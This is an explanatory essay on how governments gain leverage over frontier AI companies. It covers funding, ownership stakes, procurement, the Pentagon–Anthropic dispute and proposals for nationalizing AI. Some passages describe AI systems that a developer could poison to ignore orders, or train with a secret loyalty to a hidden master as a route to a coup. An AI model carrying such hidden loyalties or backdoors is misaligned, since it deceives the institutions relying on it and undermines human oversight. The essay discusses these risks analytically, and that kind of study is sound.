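# State leverage over domestic technology firms and control of advanced AI development

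## What gives a state leverage over AI companies

Private companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments want these models for their armies, intelligence services and industries, and many also want to influence who else can have them. State leverage is a government's ability to change what a company does by making refusal worse for the company than compliance. It varies a good deal between countries. In China, the Communist Party claims authority over the strategic choices of private firms. In the United States, the people behind the leading AI companies have mostly gained their wealth from markets rather than from the governing party, though the government has recently begun buying stakes in technology companies and telling AI developers whom they may supply.

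Leverage is narrower than power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) starts from Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, and widens it to cover anything by which a state or an AI firm influences, constrains or enables the other. A subsidy counts as power in this sense, but it gives a government leverage only if the government could credibly take it away from a company that refuses a request. Singh and Reuel also stress that AI firms influence governments as well as the reverse, and that the two strengthen each other about as readily as they fight.

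### Who builds frontier AI, and what they need

Industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The United States produced more of them than China, but the exact numbers are uncertain. One edition of the index's research chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for that year, while the web edition lists 59 and 35.

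Private dominance of such an important technology is fairly new. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that public money and public research drove American work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, while the biggest drivers of AI innovation today are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

These companies cannot build anything without a handful of things that other people control.

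- **Chips.** A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes.
- **Electricity.** Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres of all kinds will use around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than double the present amount.
- **Capital.** Training and running large models costs more than most companies, and many governments, could raise.
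- **Skilled staff.** The United States attracts the most talented AI researchers and China trains close to half of the top tier, according to Segal. The American pull has weakened: The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives an 89 percent drop in AI talent migration to the United States.
- **Permission to sell.** Export rules, security reviews and procurement bans can all close a market to a finished product.

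A government that can interrupt one of these has leverage over the companies. But it is at a disadvantage because the companies understand their models better than regulators do, and this gap may be growing. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Officials will struggle to dictate how a company trains its models if they don't know how it trained earlier ones.

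### Public and private money

Money explains much of the private lead. Federal agencies spent an estimated $4.19 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, or about $3.34 billion without the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA. These totals are calculated from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in calendar year 2025, and compares it with public contracts and grants for the whole period from 2013 to 2024. For China, Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) adds an estimate for guidance funds, which Chinese governments set up to steer investment into favoured industries.

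| What the figure counts | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research, without the Defense Department and DARPA (estimate) | Fiscal 2025 | $3.34 billion | NITRD, by addition |
| The same (president's request) | Fiscal 2026 | $2.19 billion | NITRD, by addition |
| US public AI contracts and grants | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| US private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
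| Chinese private AI investment | 2025 | $12.4 billion | The Next Web |
| Chinese guidance-fund money in AI firms (estimate) | 2000–2023 | $184 billion | Stanford HAI |

In 2025, private investors put about $86 into AI for each dollar the federal government spent on non-defence AI research, or about $68 if defence research is included. Private investment also pays for data centres and sales staff, and the federal figure leaves out what agencies spend on AI products, but no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap.

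Segal instead compares roughly $3.3 billion of non-defence research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024, and the private figure has more than doubled since. The public figure matches the $3,316.1 million on NITRD's older web page, but that was a budget request, and the agencies listed there include several defence offices. The fall to $2.19 billion in the table is also a request. Actual AI spending in fiscal 2026 is probably higher, because Congress gave all five research agencies reviewed in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president requested, and gave the National Science Foundation 124 percent more.

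State funding appears to matter more in China than in the United States. China's guidance funds averaged nearly $8 billion a year over 24 years, not far below private investment in China in 2025, so a Chinese AI firm may well have the state among its backers. American private investment was 23 times Chinese private investment that year, and an American laboratory that lost every federal research grant would hardly be affected. Washington's leverage, if it has any, must therefore come from something other than research funding.

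### Ownership, control and outside options

Ownership is a legal claim on a company's shares and profits, while control is the ability to decide what the company does. A state can have one with little of the other, though debates about "nationalizing" AI often conflate them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants governments that take stakes in AI firms to hold them through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended, which would give them ownership with almost no control. The US government's arrangement with US Steel is closer to control without ownership. The government has a golden share, a small state holding that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the 2025 deal lets the government veto some of the steelmaker's decisions.

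A state's leverage also depends on whether it controls the development, release or use of AI. Control over development lets a government decide what a company trains, on how many chips and with which safeguards. Control over release covers when a finished model goes out and which customers receive it, and control over use covers what those customers may do with it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a great deal of control over release, but it does not show that the administration could tell either company what to train next or make it accept every military use of its existing models, which was the point at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

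A government's leverage over an AI company depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if the two stop dealing with each other. A company may have other customers or another country to move to. Singh and Reuel observe that AI firms can deter strict oversight by threatening to relocate, citing Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024. The threat is probably weaker from a frontier laboratory in the United States. Such a laboratory can move its head office in a month, but most of the computing power it depends on is in the United States. According to Segal, the country had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do) in May 2025, compared with 15 percent for China.

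Governments have outside options too. A government that can switch to a rival supplier, or train a decent model in its own laboratories, loses little by breaking with a single company.

### Five kinds of lever

*Law and licensing.* A government can forbid an activity, require it, or allow it only under licence. Singh and Reuel's examples include antitrust suits, fines, export controls and compulsory safety evaluations. These powers apply even to companies that want nothing from the state, and they can take effect quickly. For example, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026 and lifted them on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. But officials need a legal basis for using these powers, and a court may decide they lack one.

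*Purchasing.* A government can give or withhold contracts. In July 2025 four American AI companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Even if all four reached the ceiling, the $800 million total would be under 0.3 percent of that year's private AI investment. A frontier company can withstand losing such a contract, but the loss becomes serious when the government can also induce other customers to leave, for instance by telling its contractors not to use the company's products.

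Owning shares in a company can give a state votes, board seats or simply a reason for executives to take an official's call. CBS News reports that the second Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, for commitments of about $10 billion, most of it for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, calling the stakes in the AI supply chain a potentially "important point of leverage" for a future president who wanted to regulate the industry. Some of the demand for public ownership comes from the industry. Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to hand 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Kalash suggests that a public stake can work as political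 insurance for an AI company, because a government that profits from the company may be slower to investigate it. In that case, ownership weakens the state's legal leverage.

*Supply of scarce inputs.* The state can ration things that companies need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Singh and Reuel write that it could cut AI firms off from public grids, public cloud resources or semiconductors, or threaten to do so. The state can also use the same inputs as rewards. India offers domestic developers public funding and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. This leverage is strongest over young companies, because a large one may have its own data centres and long-term power contracts.

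*Personal and party pressure.* Officials can put pressure on the people who run a company rather than on the company itself. In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced the government's stake in Intel and said he had suggested it to Tan, who agreed, CBS News reports. The timing doesn't prove that the pressure led to the deal, but executives at other companies could reasonably see it as a warning. China has permanent channels for such pressure, since the ruling party has committees inside private firms and the state holds golden shares in some of them.

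Some of these levers are harder to resist than others. A company can challenge a licence condition in court or replace a lost contract, but a chief executive who fears for his own position has no obvious place to appeal, and shareholders may prefer that he give way.

### From party-loyal firms to an independent elite

Countries differ in how their AI companies relate to the state before any dispute begins. At one end is the party-loyal firm, often privately owned, whose leaders accept the ruling party's authority over its strategic choices. China is the main example. Segal writes that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, but he has little doubt that the party is in command, setting long-term strategy and directing private effort toward government goals. Disputes in such a system may never become visible because companies do not start disputes they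 expect to lose.

State-owned champions are companies that a government owns in whole or large part and backs as the country's entrant in AI. Kalash describes the Gulf states as building AI with sovereign wealth capital, and the United Arab Emirates fits that description. The government controls such a company through an owner's ordinary right to appoint and dismiss managers, so it needs no party organisation inside the firm. The government may still lack a frontier model, because owning a company does not supply the chips or researchers needed to build one.

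An independent technology elite is at the far end, made up of founders, executives and investors whose wealth and position do not depend on the ruling party's favour. The United States is the usual example. Such people can refuse a state's request without losing their wealth or jobs, which makes their refusals more likely and more believable.

Real cases mix all of these. Contrary to the textbook version of American capitalism, the American government now holds shares in dozens of companies, has a veto at one steelmaker and has publicly demanded the resignation of a chipmaker's chief executive. China has private AI companies with private investors and commercial aims. Sarvam AI would be hard to place on the range if the Indian government did take its stake. A company can also move along the range. If a public fund held 5 percent of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI would still be a private company,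 but its executives would have one more reason to keep the government content. The labels are therefore a rough guide to what a company's leaders stand to lose by refusing the government, and the details of a case can easily outweigh them.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Suppose a government asks an AI company to drop a restriction on how officials may use its model. Complying would cost the company 300, because some staff would resign and some customers would leave. Refusing would lose it a government contract worth 100. The company refuses because it would lose less.

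The government then adds a threat. If the company refuses, the government will also ban it from serving other customers, whose business is worth 2,000. The ban might be unlawful. The company's lawyers put the probability that the courts would let it stand at 20 percent. The expected loss from refusing is now:

100 + (0.20 × 2,000) = 500

That is more than 300, so the company complies. To find the break-even point, write *p* for the probability that the courts let the ban stand, and set the two losses equal:

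100 + (*p* × 2,000) = 300, which gives *p* = 0.10

The company complies if the threat has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving in court and refuses if the chance is lower. The threat therefore works even with an 80 percent chance of failing in court. Court rulings can also affect companies that never litigate. If a ruling in someone else's case cut the probability from 20 percent to 5, the expected loss would fall to 200 and the company would refuse. Actual rulings have so far been less clear. In Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's sanctions, Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked one designation and an appeals court upheld another.

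The company's decision also depends on the other assumptions. If it could win back half of the banned business abroad, the ban would cost it 1,000 and the break-even probability would rise to 20 percent, leaving the company in the example with no reason to prefer complying or refusing. Slow courts make refusal less attractive. If the ban took effect at once and cost the company 150 before a judge struck it down, refusal would cost at least 250 whatever the judge decided, and the break-even probability would drop to under 3 percent. A company that could not survive losing 2,000 would give in at an even lower probability, because its directors would consider the risk of ruin as well as the average loss.

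The example also assumes that the company believes the threat. A government that carried it out would itself lose the model, which its soldiers or analysts might rely on. The company should take the threat seriously if the government has three other suppliers, but if the government has none, the company might reasonably refuse and expect it to back down.

People disagree over who should win this bargain and who does. Some hold that governments must be able to command AI companies. Others see independent companies as a check on the state, and would take a well-founded refusal as a sign that the system is working. Others think party leadership gives a state a kind of lasting control that contracts and lawsuits cannot. Still others think technology companies have outgrown the state, so old assumptions about who can coerce whom no longer hold.

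Values account for part of the disagreement, but much of it turns on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Can a government compel a company that refuses?
- Can it decide who may use a model?
- How far does party authority reach inside Chinese AI companies?
- Does political control cost a country capability?
- Do loyal companies deliver what armies and security services want?

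## The view that governments must be able to command AI companies

People who want governments to be able to command AI companies point out that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. An elected government has to answer for a lost battle or an attack on a city, so in their view its suppliers should have no veto over how it defends the country. Some ask only for unrestricted use of the models that the armed forces buy. Others think the state will have to take charge of developing the most powerful systems.

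### What the Pentagon asked for

The narrower demand became American policy in January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9 as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior military leaders. It was one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on January 12, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Holland & Knight.

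Hegseth's reasoning is mostly about speed. He calls military AI a race and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", he also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put language permitting "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

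The memorandum binds officials, not companies. A developer that dislikes the clause can decline to sell, so Hegseth was setting terms as a buyer. The later dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, was about whether the department could do more than buy from another company.

Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, has made the democratic case at the greatest length. He spent years as a Silicon Valley executive before joining the government (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, Michael explains that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the department complies. He argues that a company that adds rules "above and beyond what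 Congress has passed" is making policy without a mandate, which he calls "not democratic".

Michael's example is a hypersonic missile launched from China, which the United States has 90 seconds to shoot down. If human reactions are too slow, someone must decide in advance how much to leave to software, and Michael wants laws and regulations to settle the question rather than a company's terms of service. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put a similar case to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early December 2025, and that the answer outraged him.

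Michael also has practical worries about relying on a developer's software in combat. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company that supplies Anthropic's Claude models to the military, whether the operation had used them. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Michael took it as a warning, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He imagined the software going down or refusing an instruction during the next such raid, and realised that the military had no alternative supplier. He also fears that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or ignore orders. No army can test a model against every request it might receive in combat, so commanders have to trust the developer's intentions as well as its engineering.

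### The monopoly of force

The more ambitious claim is that AI will become too powerful to stay outside the state's monopoly of force, the principle that only the state may control the means of large-scale violence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first, and argues that a chief executive with sole control of it might be able to overthrow the government.

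Aschenbrenner admits that governments are often slow and incompetent but argues that the alternatives are worse. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained state power, in his view, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories failed their first test. He also argues that democracies do not let companies have nuclear weapons as a check on the government's. He adds that a start-up cannot protect its models from determined Chinese espionage, and that competition will tempt companies to neglect safety when caution matters most.

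Rivalry with China makes government command seem more urgent to those who favor it. If Beijing can direct its companies to serve the army, a Pentagon that has to negotiate each use starts at a disadvantage. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) agrees that China has far more coercive leverage over its private sector than the United States does, but argues that seizing a leading laboratory could drive away the researchers who made it useful. That gives Beijing a reason to steer private companies rather than absorb them. China's example may therefore be a better argument for influence over companies than for outright command.

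Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a forecast rather than a recommendation. He wrote that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His earliest date was late 2026, so the forecast has not yet failed, but as of October 2026 the laboratories are still private competitors.

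He was more accurate about what would alarm Washington. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems. In 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and the Cairo Review links Washington's debate over releasing new models to that decision.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gives companies a political reason to comply. At an investors' summit in Washington held by the venture capital firm a16z (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*, 2026), he warned that an industry which destroys white-collar jobs while defying the military will bring about the "nationalization of our technology" (Gioino, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, 2026). He predicted a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree on little except that the state should take over the technology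 companies.

Palantir has a commercial interest here, since its military products rely on models such as Claude and a dispute could cut off its access to them. Compliance might not protect the industry from the backlash Karp predicts, since an accountant who loses her job to AI will hardly feel better knowing that the company responsible also supplies the army.

Others in the industry have some sympathy with the view. Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, reports that David Ulevitch, who runs a16z's fund for investments in national interests, rejects the idea that a supplier should keep the ability to switch off its product. Futurism quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying he had long thought AGI "might be better" as a government project, though he considered this unlikely on the current course.

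### Soft nationalization

A rival forecast appeared in 2024, partly in response to Aschenbrenner. Its proponents expected soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over companies through contracts, rules and security demands, without a takeover of ownership. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Private American companies will probably be the first to build AI that affects the balance of military power.
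2. The US government is determined to keep its military and technological lead, so it will want control over those companies.
3. It mainly needs control over uses that bear on national security, such as weapons and hacking, and over China's access. It has much less reason to run the commercial business.
4. It will therefore choose the least disruptive measures that meet its needs, add stronger ones if those fail, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

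The analysis lists thirteen groups of levers, which fall into four families:

- **Management.** The government could inspect laboratories, station officials inside them, demand board seats or run joint projects.
- **Operations.** It could license large training runs, vet customers, forbid certain uses or cap computing power.
- **Security.** It could require staff to hold clearances, classify research and set rules for cybersecurity and for containing dangerous models.
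- **Finance.** It could take a minority stake, a golden share or the whole company, or it could cap profits.

Proponents think a full takeover is unlikely because it would remove the competition that helped put American companies ahead. It would also be very hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built AI into the rest of their businesses, so the government would have to buy an enormous company or break one up. The Cairo Review also raises unresolved questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law.

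Critics reply that these obstacles seem decisive only while officials regard AI as an ordinary, if important, industry. A government that believed superintelligence was near might act despite them. Aschenbrenner compares this to March 2020, when Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks.

Events up to late 2026 mostly favour the soft version. The companies are still privately owned, but the government has gained influence over how they release models. The Cairo Review describes an executive order of June 2026 that rejects licensing but invites developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Some executives reportedly now think officials expect early access. The temporary restrictions on Anthropic's models that same month went further. The government's stake in Intel shows that it is also willing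 to use financial leverage, though so far it has done so with a chipmaker rather than a frontier laboratory.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI developers to share safety-test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give national defence orders priority and direct industry to fill them. The Trump administration revoked the order in 2025, and its own arrangement is voluntary, so the government gave up a binding power while the models were becoming more capable.

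The analysis also misjudged what the government would want. It listed possible federal bans on autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company wanted limits on those uses and the Pentagon wanted the limits removed.

### Three designs for a national project

A government that found these levers too weak could take over existing companies, build its own laboratory or form a partnership with industry.

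| Design | Who owns it | Where staff and chips come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The state, after buying or seizing companies | The companies, if staff agree to stay | Lawsuits, compensation and resignations |
| State-run laboratory | The state, from the start | Recruitment, and chips bought or diverted from companies | A slow start, and great power in one institution |
| Public-private partnership | Mostly the companies | Contracts and shared funding | Companies keep much of their bargaining power |

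Takeover offers the most control on paper, but the government would be buying companies whose value lies largely in people who can leave.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether the president could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

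Her safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model, emergency pauses that ordinary technical staff could trigger, and a separate audit team. So even a state-owned laboratory would need people with the power to stop its work, though they would at least get that power from Congress rather than from a company's founders.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the F-35 fighter jet programme as a model for a partnership. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and allied governments share the cost in return for access. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

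Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies on seven qualities. The allied partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security, and the private project only on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, not measurements. Most of the partnership's advantage comes from involving several democratic governments, so a purely American partnership would probably rank lower.

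Aschenbrenner's own proposal is also a kind of partnership, a joint venture between the government, cloud providers and AI laboratories on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. But any plan that merges the laboratories would leave the military dependent on a single developer again, which conflicts with what the Pentagon's leaders say they need. Hegseth's memorandum ranks competition above central planning, and Michael wants several suppliers on identical terms because he needs "redundancy".

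### Whether accountability requires command

Elected officials should have the last word on when and how a country fights, but that doesn't mean a supplier must accept every contract term. If a company won't sell its model for surveillance, the government can still conduct lawful surveillance with other tools, so the company has limited its own product rather than made national policy.

Michael's complaint is more convincing when the Pentagon has no alternative supplier, as was roughly the case in early 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model cleared for classified networks. By March, Ma reports, the Pentagon had brought in OpenAI and xAI and was trying to add Google, so it had alternatives. The problem would return if every supplier insisted on the same restriction, because the companies would then together hold a veto that voters had not approved.

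The reliability argument is much stronger against refusals during an operation than against refusals before a contract is signed. A developer could disclose its restrictions, let the military test the model and promise not to alter or withdraw it during a mission. The Pentagon would then know what it was buying, and if the restrictions ruled out a necessary defence against missiles, it could find another system before an attack.

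Authority over training is a larger demand. Some of Anthropic's restrictions are in its contracts, and others are safeguards built into Claude (Fortune, 2026). Deleting the contract terms would leave those safeguards in place, so the military might still have a model that refuses. Hegseth's memorandum already touches on training by rejecting models with "ideological tuning" and ordering benchmarks for objectivity. Any buyer may set specifications and reject products that fail them, but the government would need a law to force a developer to train a different model, because responsibility for the armed forces does not by itself confer that power.

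The officials who answer for a decision may also understand the technology less well than its makers. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons partly because he considers current models too unreliable for them. If he is right, a model that follows orders could endanger troops just as much as one that doesn't. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that she saw nothing wrong with Anthropic asking about military use, because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". These risks do not give a company the right to overrule a commander, but a commander accountable for the result has good reason to listen to the company's warnings.

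### When the law is silent

Michael's democratic argument depends on Congress having already decided what the military may do, which it has not done for some new uses. According to Fortune, Amodei argues that AI can now combine location records, browsing histories and social connections, each harmless by itself, into a detailed portrait of any American. Legislators who wrote rules for collecting single records may never have considered that a machine could easily assemble millions of them.

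An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a company's AI for anything the law does not forbid. The government's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what the law forbids, often in secret. The choice in such a case is between the executive's judgment and the company's, and Congress has endorsed neither. On autonomous weapons, Michael points to long-standing Defense Department regulations, but a department can generally rewrite its own regulations, and a company that accepts the clause accepts those future changes as well.

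Supporters of government command can answer that an elected president, subject to courts and congressional oversight, still has a better claim than a chief executive to fill gaps in the law. This argument is persuasive in an emergency. If a missile is 90 seconds away, somebody has to act under whatever rules exist, and it should be the government. The argument is much less persuasive for a surveillance programme that takes months to build, because the government has time to ask Congress for permission.

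## The view that independent companies are a check on the state

People who want AI companies to stay independent see their freedom to refuse the state as a protection for the public. An official who cannot compel a company has to persuade it, and if it refuses, the public may learn what the official wanted. On this view, the state should not be able to command companies, though companies need not run the army or approve its operations.

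Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the main reason for worrying about this now. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to do terrible things. An army of autonomous drones would remove that limit. Amodei fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could use such an army without anyone else's cooperation.

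Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He still wants democracies to arm themselves with AI in every way except "those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He considers autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Amodei is an interested party, since his company sells to the military and benefits from a reputation for restraint.

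### What a refusal can reveal

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's two restrictions, which cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another contractor, and he promised to help with the changeover. By his account, Anthropic's contracts had never included either use, and as far as the company knew, this had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If so, the refusal took away nothing the department already had, and the dispute was about what it might do later.

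The statement also publicized the fact that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, which many people probably did not know. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's clause, people would have had much less reason to discuss this.

However, a company can only expose what it knows about. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government has little need to explain each use to its supplier, and secrecy rules may stop employees who find out about a use from telling anyone. A refusal is therefore most informative before the company signs a contract.

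### Free speech and property

Defenders of independent companies often fail to distinguish three arguments, which concern free speech and property, technical reliability, and the dispersion of power. The first is that a company may decide what to sell and on what terms, and that officials may not punish it for its opinions.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can exclude the supplier from government contracts. Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge it. Four technology trade associations supported the challenge in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's sanctions.

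The associations make two free-speech claims. They call Claude an "expressive product" and argue that forcing a company to alter its message may amount to compelled speech. They rely on a 1974 Supreme Court ruling that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from candidates the papers had criticised. They also argue that the government may not use procurement to retaliate against a company for its views.

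The associations also argue that nothing in procurement law lets the Pentagon treat a disagreement over contract terms as grounds for finding that a supplier is a security risk. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, usually on commercial terms.

The retaliation claim seems stronger than the compelled-speech claim. A model's written answers look like speech, but it is less obvious that software choosing a target for a drone is expressing anything. These rights protect a company whatever its motives, so a developer eager to sell surveillance tools could rely on the same freedom to choose its customers and terms.

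### Technical reliability

Developers have seen their models fail in tests and know some of the conditions that cause the failures. Amodei argues against fully autonomous weapons largely because current models are unreliable, though he accepts that such weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but he says the department did not accept.

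An objection of this kind should no longer apply once the models are good enough. It also has little to do with mass surveillance, where the main fear is that the technology will work well, so a company that opposes both uses needs a separate argument for each.

A developer may not always warn others about the risks it finds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei himself worries that the leaders of rich AI companies will be tempted to play down risks and hide alarming test results. Outside testers with good access to the models could catch some of what a company conceals and judge whether its stated technical reason for refusing a contract is real.

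### Dispersion of power

The third argument is about preventing a small group from taking over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways advanced AI could help it do so:

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** AI systems could replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation a leader now needs, and obey where some of those people would have refused.
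2. **Secret loyalties.** Someone could train a system to serve a hidden master. If the army and other institutions then adopted it, they would be relying on software that could turn against them.
3. **Exclusive access.** One group could have much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Having several independent developers would help most against exclusive access, because rivals could supply comparable systems to legislatures, courts and other parts of government. The developers might also help find secret loyalties in one another's models by testing them. They offer less protection against openly loyal systems, because a president needs only one obedient supplier to start replacing soldiers who might refuse an order.

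Davidson and his co-authors analyze possible routes to power, but no AI-enabled coup has happened to check their work against. The analysis also gives no reason to trust companies more than governments. It includes the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power, and an executive who controls a model's training may find it easier than a president to build a secret loyalty into it.

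### If the companies are few and act alike

Only a few companies can build frontier models, and they may not act very independently of one another. In a presentation at Brookings, the former US communications regulator Tom Wheeler (2025) compared AI model makers with the companies that had closed off an earlier, more open internet. He described the model makers as the "Same People Following Same Strategy", with control over data, computing power and distribution.

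The free speech and property argument still holds, because a company's legal rights do not depend on how many competitors it has. But those rights would do little to restrain the government if every company chose to cooperate. The argument from technical reliability also mostly holds. A model that misidentifies targets is dangerous however many companies sell similar ones, and a single honest developer can provide the evidence. But similar companies might miss the same problem or all keep quiet about it.

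Dispersion of power mostly fails. Five companies whose leaders all want the president's favour offer little more protection than one.

The number of companies also affects refusal in a less obvious way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 70 percent chance of refusing an objectionable request. A government with one possible supplier has a 70 percent chance of going without. If there are four suppliers and each decides independently, the government goes without only if all of them refuse:

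0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

So competition cuts the chance of stopping the request from 70 percent to 24 percent. But the chance that at least one company refuses, and can alert the public, rises:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.99

If the four always act alike, both figures return to 70 percent. Independent companies are therefore much better at raising an alarm than at denying a government what it wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this pattern. The company's refusal caused a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon soon had other suppliers.

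Defenders of independence want many suppliers so that nobody monopolises the technology, but a government with many suppliers can more easily turn to another when one refuses. Those who fear a monopoly more than any particular government contract can still prefer more companies, but they should not expect one company's refusal to stop a determined government.

### Political control and invention

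In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes the separate argument that political control slows invention. He sees competition as a way of discovering which ideas and products work, because companies try different things and many of them fail. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to use political judgment to decide which companies deserve support and which technical solutions to develop, instead of leaving those choices to trial and error among competitors.

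Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He objects to proposals including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about acquiring shares. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and regulations that apply generally. NetChoice, a technology trade association, likewise calls equity stakes in AI laboratories a Trojan horse for partial nationalization.

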